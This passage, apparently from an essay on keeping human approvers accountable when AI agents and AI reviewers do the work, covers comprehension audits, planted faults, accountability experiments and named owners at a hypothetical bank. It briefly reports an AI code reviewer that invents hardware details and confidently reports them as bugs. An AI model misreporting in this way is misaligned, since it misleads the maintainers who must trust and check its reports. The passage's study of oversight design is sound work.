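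A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of how many faults one person catches. An engineer who catches nine out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to more than 99%. Planted faults can also damage trust if people don't expect them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel without asking the project first, to see whether reviewers would notice. The maintainers resented being test subjects, and in 2021 they suspended contributions from the university. The bank should tell its approvers that it plants faults, but not where or when.

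Records of approval times and overrides are easier to collect but also easier to misread. An approval that took 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, shows that nobody exercised judgement, but one that took seven minutes is much weaker evidence that somebody did, since the people who followed the robot spent about as long on each circuit board as those who worked alone. An engineer who never overrules the AI reviewer may be inattentive, or the AI reviewer may be right. The bank would learn more by checking samples of both the cases where an engineer overruled the AI reviewer and the cases where she did not.

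Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test for AI companies, called the comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. During the meeting, those people can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. The auditors give short notice to prevent cramming, and try to establish what people understood when they accepted the work, not what they have learned since.

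At least one person must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind it, but good familiarity with the main results is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field as a whole often can't. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until its people understand it. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal.

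Audits can reveal a widespread problem without covering much of the work. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would. At two audits a week, the bank would need about two months in the first case and most of a year in the second. Auditors can find problems sooner by also picking suspicious cases, such as large changes that people approved quickly.

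An audit could also become another way to humiliate the engineer. Bodkin and colleagues discuss Elish's moral crumple zone and try to avoid it by making understanding a duty of the whole team and by barring disciplinary action or bad performance reviews after a failure. They argue that contributors, unlike Elish's operators, are supposed to understand and control their work. That is less true of an approver with a quota. If she can't explain a change she had seven minutes to read, her workload is at fault, and whoever set it has to fix it.

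No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, so the grading rules are untested in practice. Bodkin and colleagues suggest piloting it first at a leading AI company, without binding restrictions. They designed the method for such companies, where the stakes may justify 90-minute meetings with expert auditors. A bank would need something shorter, perhaps ten minutes on one approved change, with questions limited to the approver's scope.

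### Accountable for what?

People check more carefully under some kinds of accountability than others. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated cockpit task and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some participants did not expect to answer for their performance. Others expected to have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response time or how well they tracked a target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors, both when the aid missed an event and when it gave a wrong instruction. Accountability for response time or tracking did not reduce these errors.

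If approvers respond in the same way, a bank that counts the changes its engineer clears each week is holding her accountable for the wrong thing. A defined scope gives her a specific judgement to get right. But the students in the experiment expected to explain themselves soon afterwards, while an engineer may approve thousands of changes before anyone asks her about one.

Research on professional pilots was less encouraging. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 research by Mosier and others to support their expectation that audits will make people check more. Pilots who felt more accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors, but telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable made no difference. Careful pilots may have felt more accountable to begin with. A written scope could also make no difference if the engineer regards it as a formality.

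In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that is interested in how they decided and whose views they can't guess. People who learn this only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. Most incident reviews come after a failure and focus on the outcome, so they do little to improve the original check. Random audits fit these conditions better if approvers know that any decision may be audited. So did the individual feedback that kept people careful in Cymek's monitoring experiment.

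None of these experiments tested scopes of approval, and there seems to be no study that compares scoped sign-offs with ordinary ones in a chain of people and AI systems. The working models don't provide that evidence either, because kernel developers, medicine makers and banks adopted their rules without a comparison group and designed them mainly for people. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of firms said that the senior managers' rules had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator that answer.

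The bank could run such a test itself by randomly giving some changes a plain "approve" button and others a stated question with the relevant evidence, with the same total time allowed for both. Planted faults would show which version catches more. To learn about blame, the bank could ask managers to assess the same invented failure with each kind of record. If scopes only made people better at explaining whose job something was, the managers' assessments would differ between the two versions, but the number of faults caught would be about the same.

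### Gaps, paperwork and powerless owners

Narrow scopes may discourage people from looking beyond them. The engineer used to feel vaguely responsible for the whole rule, which might sometimes have made her ask about the customers, but now she can point to the table. Her duty to report known problems covers only those she notices, and she may notice fewer if she stops looking. This drawback is largest where one person used to have enough time to consider everything, and smaller at the bank, where the engineer never had that time.

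Gaps can also appear after the bank has drawn up a good table. If the developers let the AI agent change customers' credit limits as well as fraud rules, no approver's scope will cover credit limits, even though every sign-off will still look complete. The head of fraud systems has to review the questions every month and whenever the agent gets a new task. That person will still miss some gaps, but customers and colleagues will know whom to tell when they find one.

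Writing everything down takes time that reviewers don't have. One extra minute for each of the engineer's 68 changes would take up about 14% of her reviewing time. The kernel reduces the writing by defining each tag once, so a reviewer can refer to a full statement with a single line. The bank could likewise define a statement for each type of change and ask the engineer to write something only in unusual cases.

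Letting AI systems write the records would shift work to the people who read them. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that Sashiko wrote more than 10,000 reviews in its first month, averaging about 3,500 words per patch. About half of this concerned bugs that no human reviewer had spotted, so much of it was worth reading, but nobody could read it all. Some of it is also wrong. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), written by a Google engineer, describes how the reviewer invents hardware details and confidently reports them as bugs, which maintainers then have to disprove. Tabba proposes treating the background information the AI reviewer works from like the kernel's own code. The bank's head of developer tools would have a similar job.

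The most serious objection is that a named owner without control is still a moral crumple zone. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advise companies to name an accountable human for every decision. This meets a real need, but a company can follow the advice by writing a name next to each AI system and changing nothing else. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". If the head of releases can't change what the gate tests or realistically stop a release, naming them as the gate's owner only makes them answerable for its failures.

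Each owner should be able to refuse the role. An owner who lacks the time, data or authority to answer the question could say so in writing, and the question would pass up the management chain until somebody supplied what was missing. The bank could then check how often owners refuse and what happens to those who do. If no owner has ever refused a scope or blocked a release, the power to do so may be only a pseudo-choice. If the engineer blocks a rule and her manager releases it anyway, the approval should carry the manager's name.
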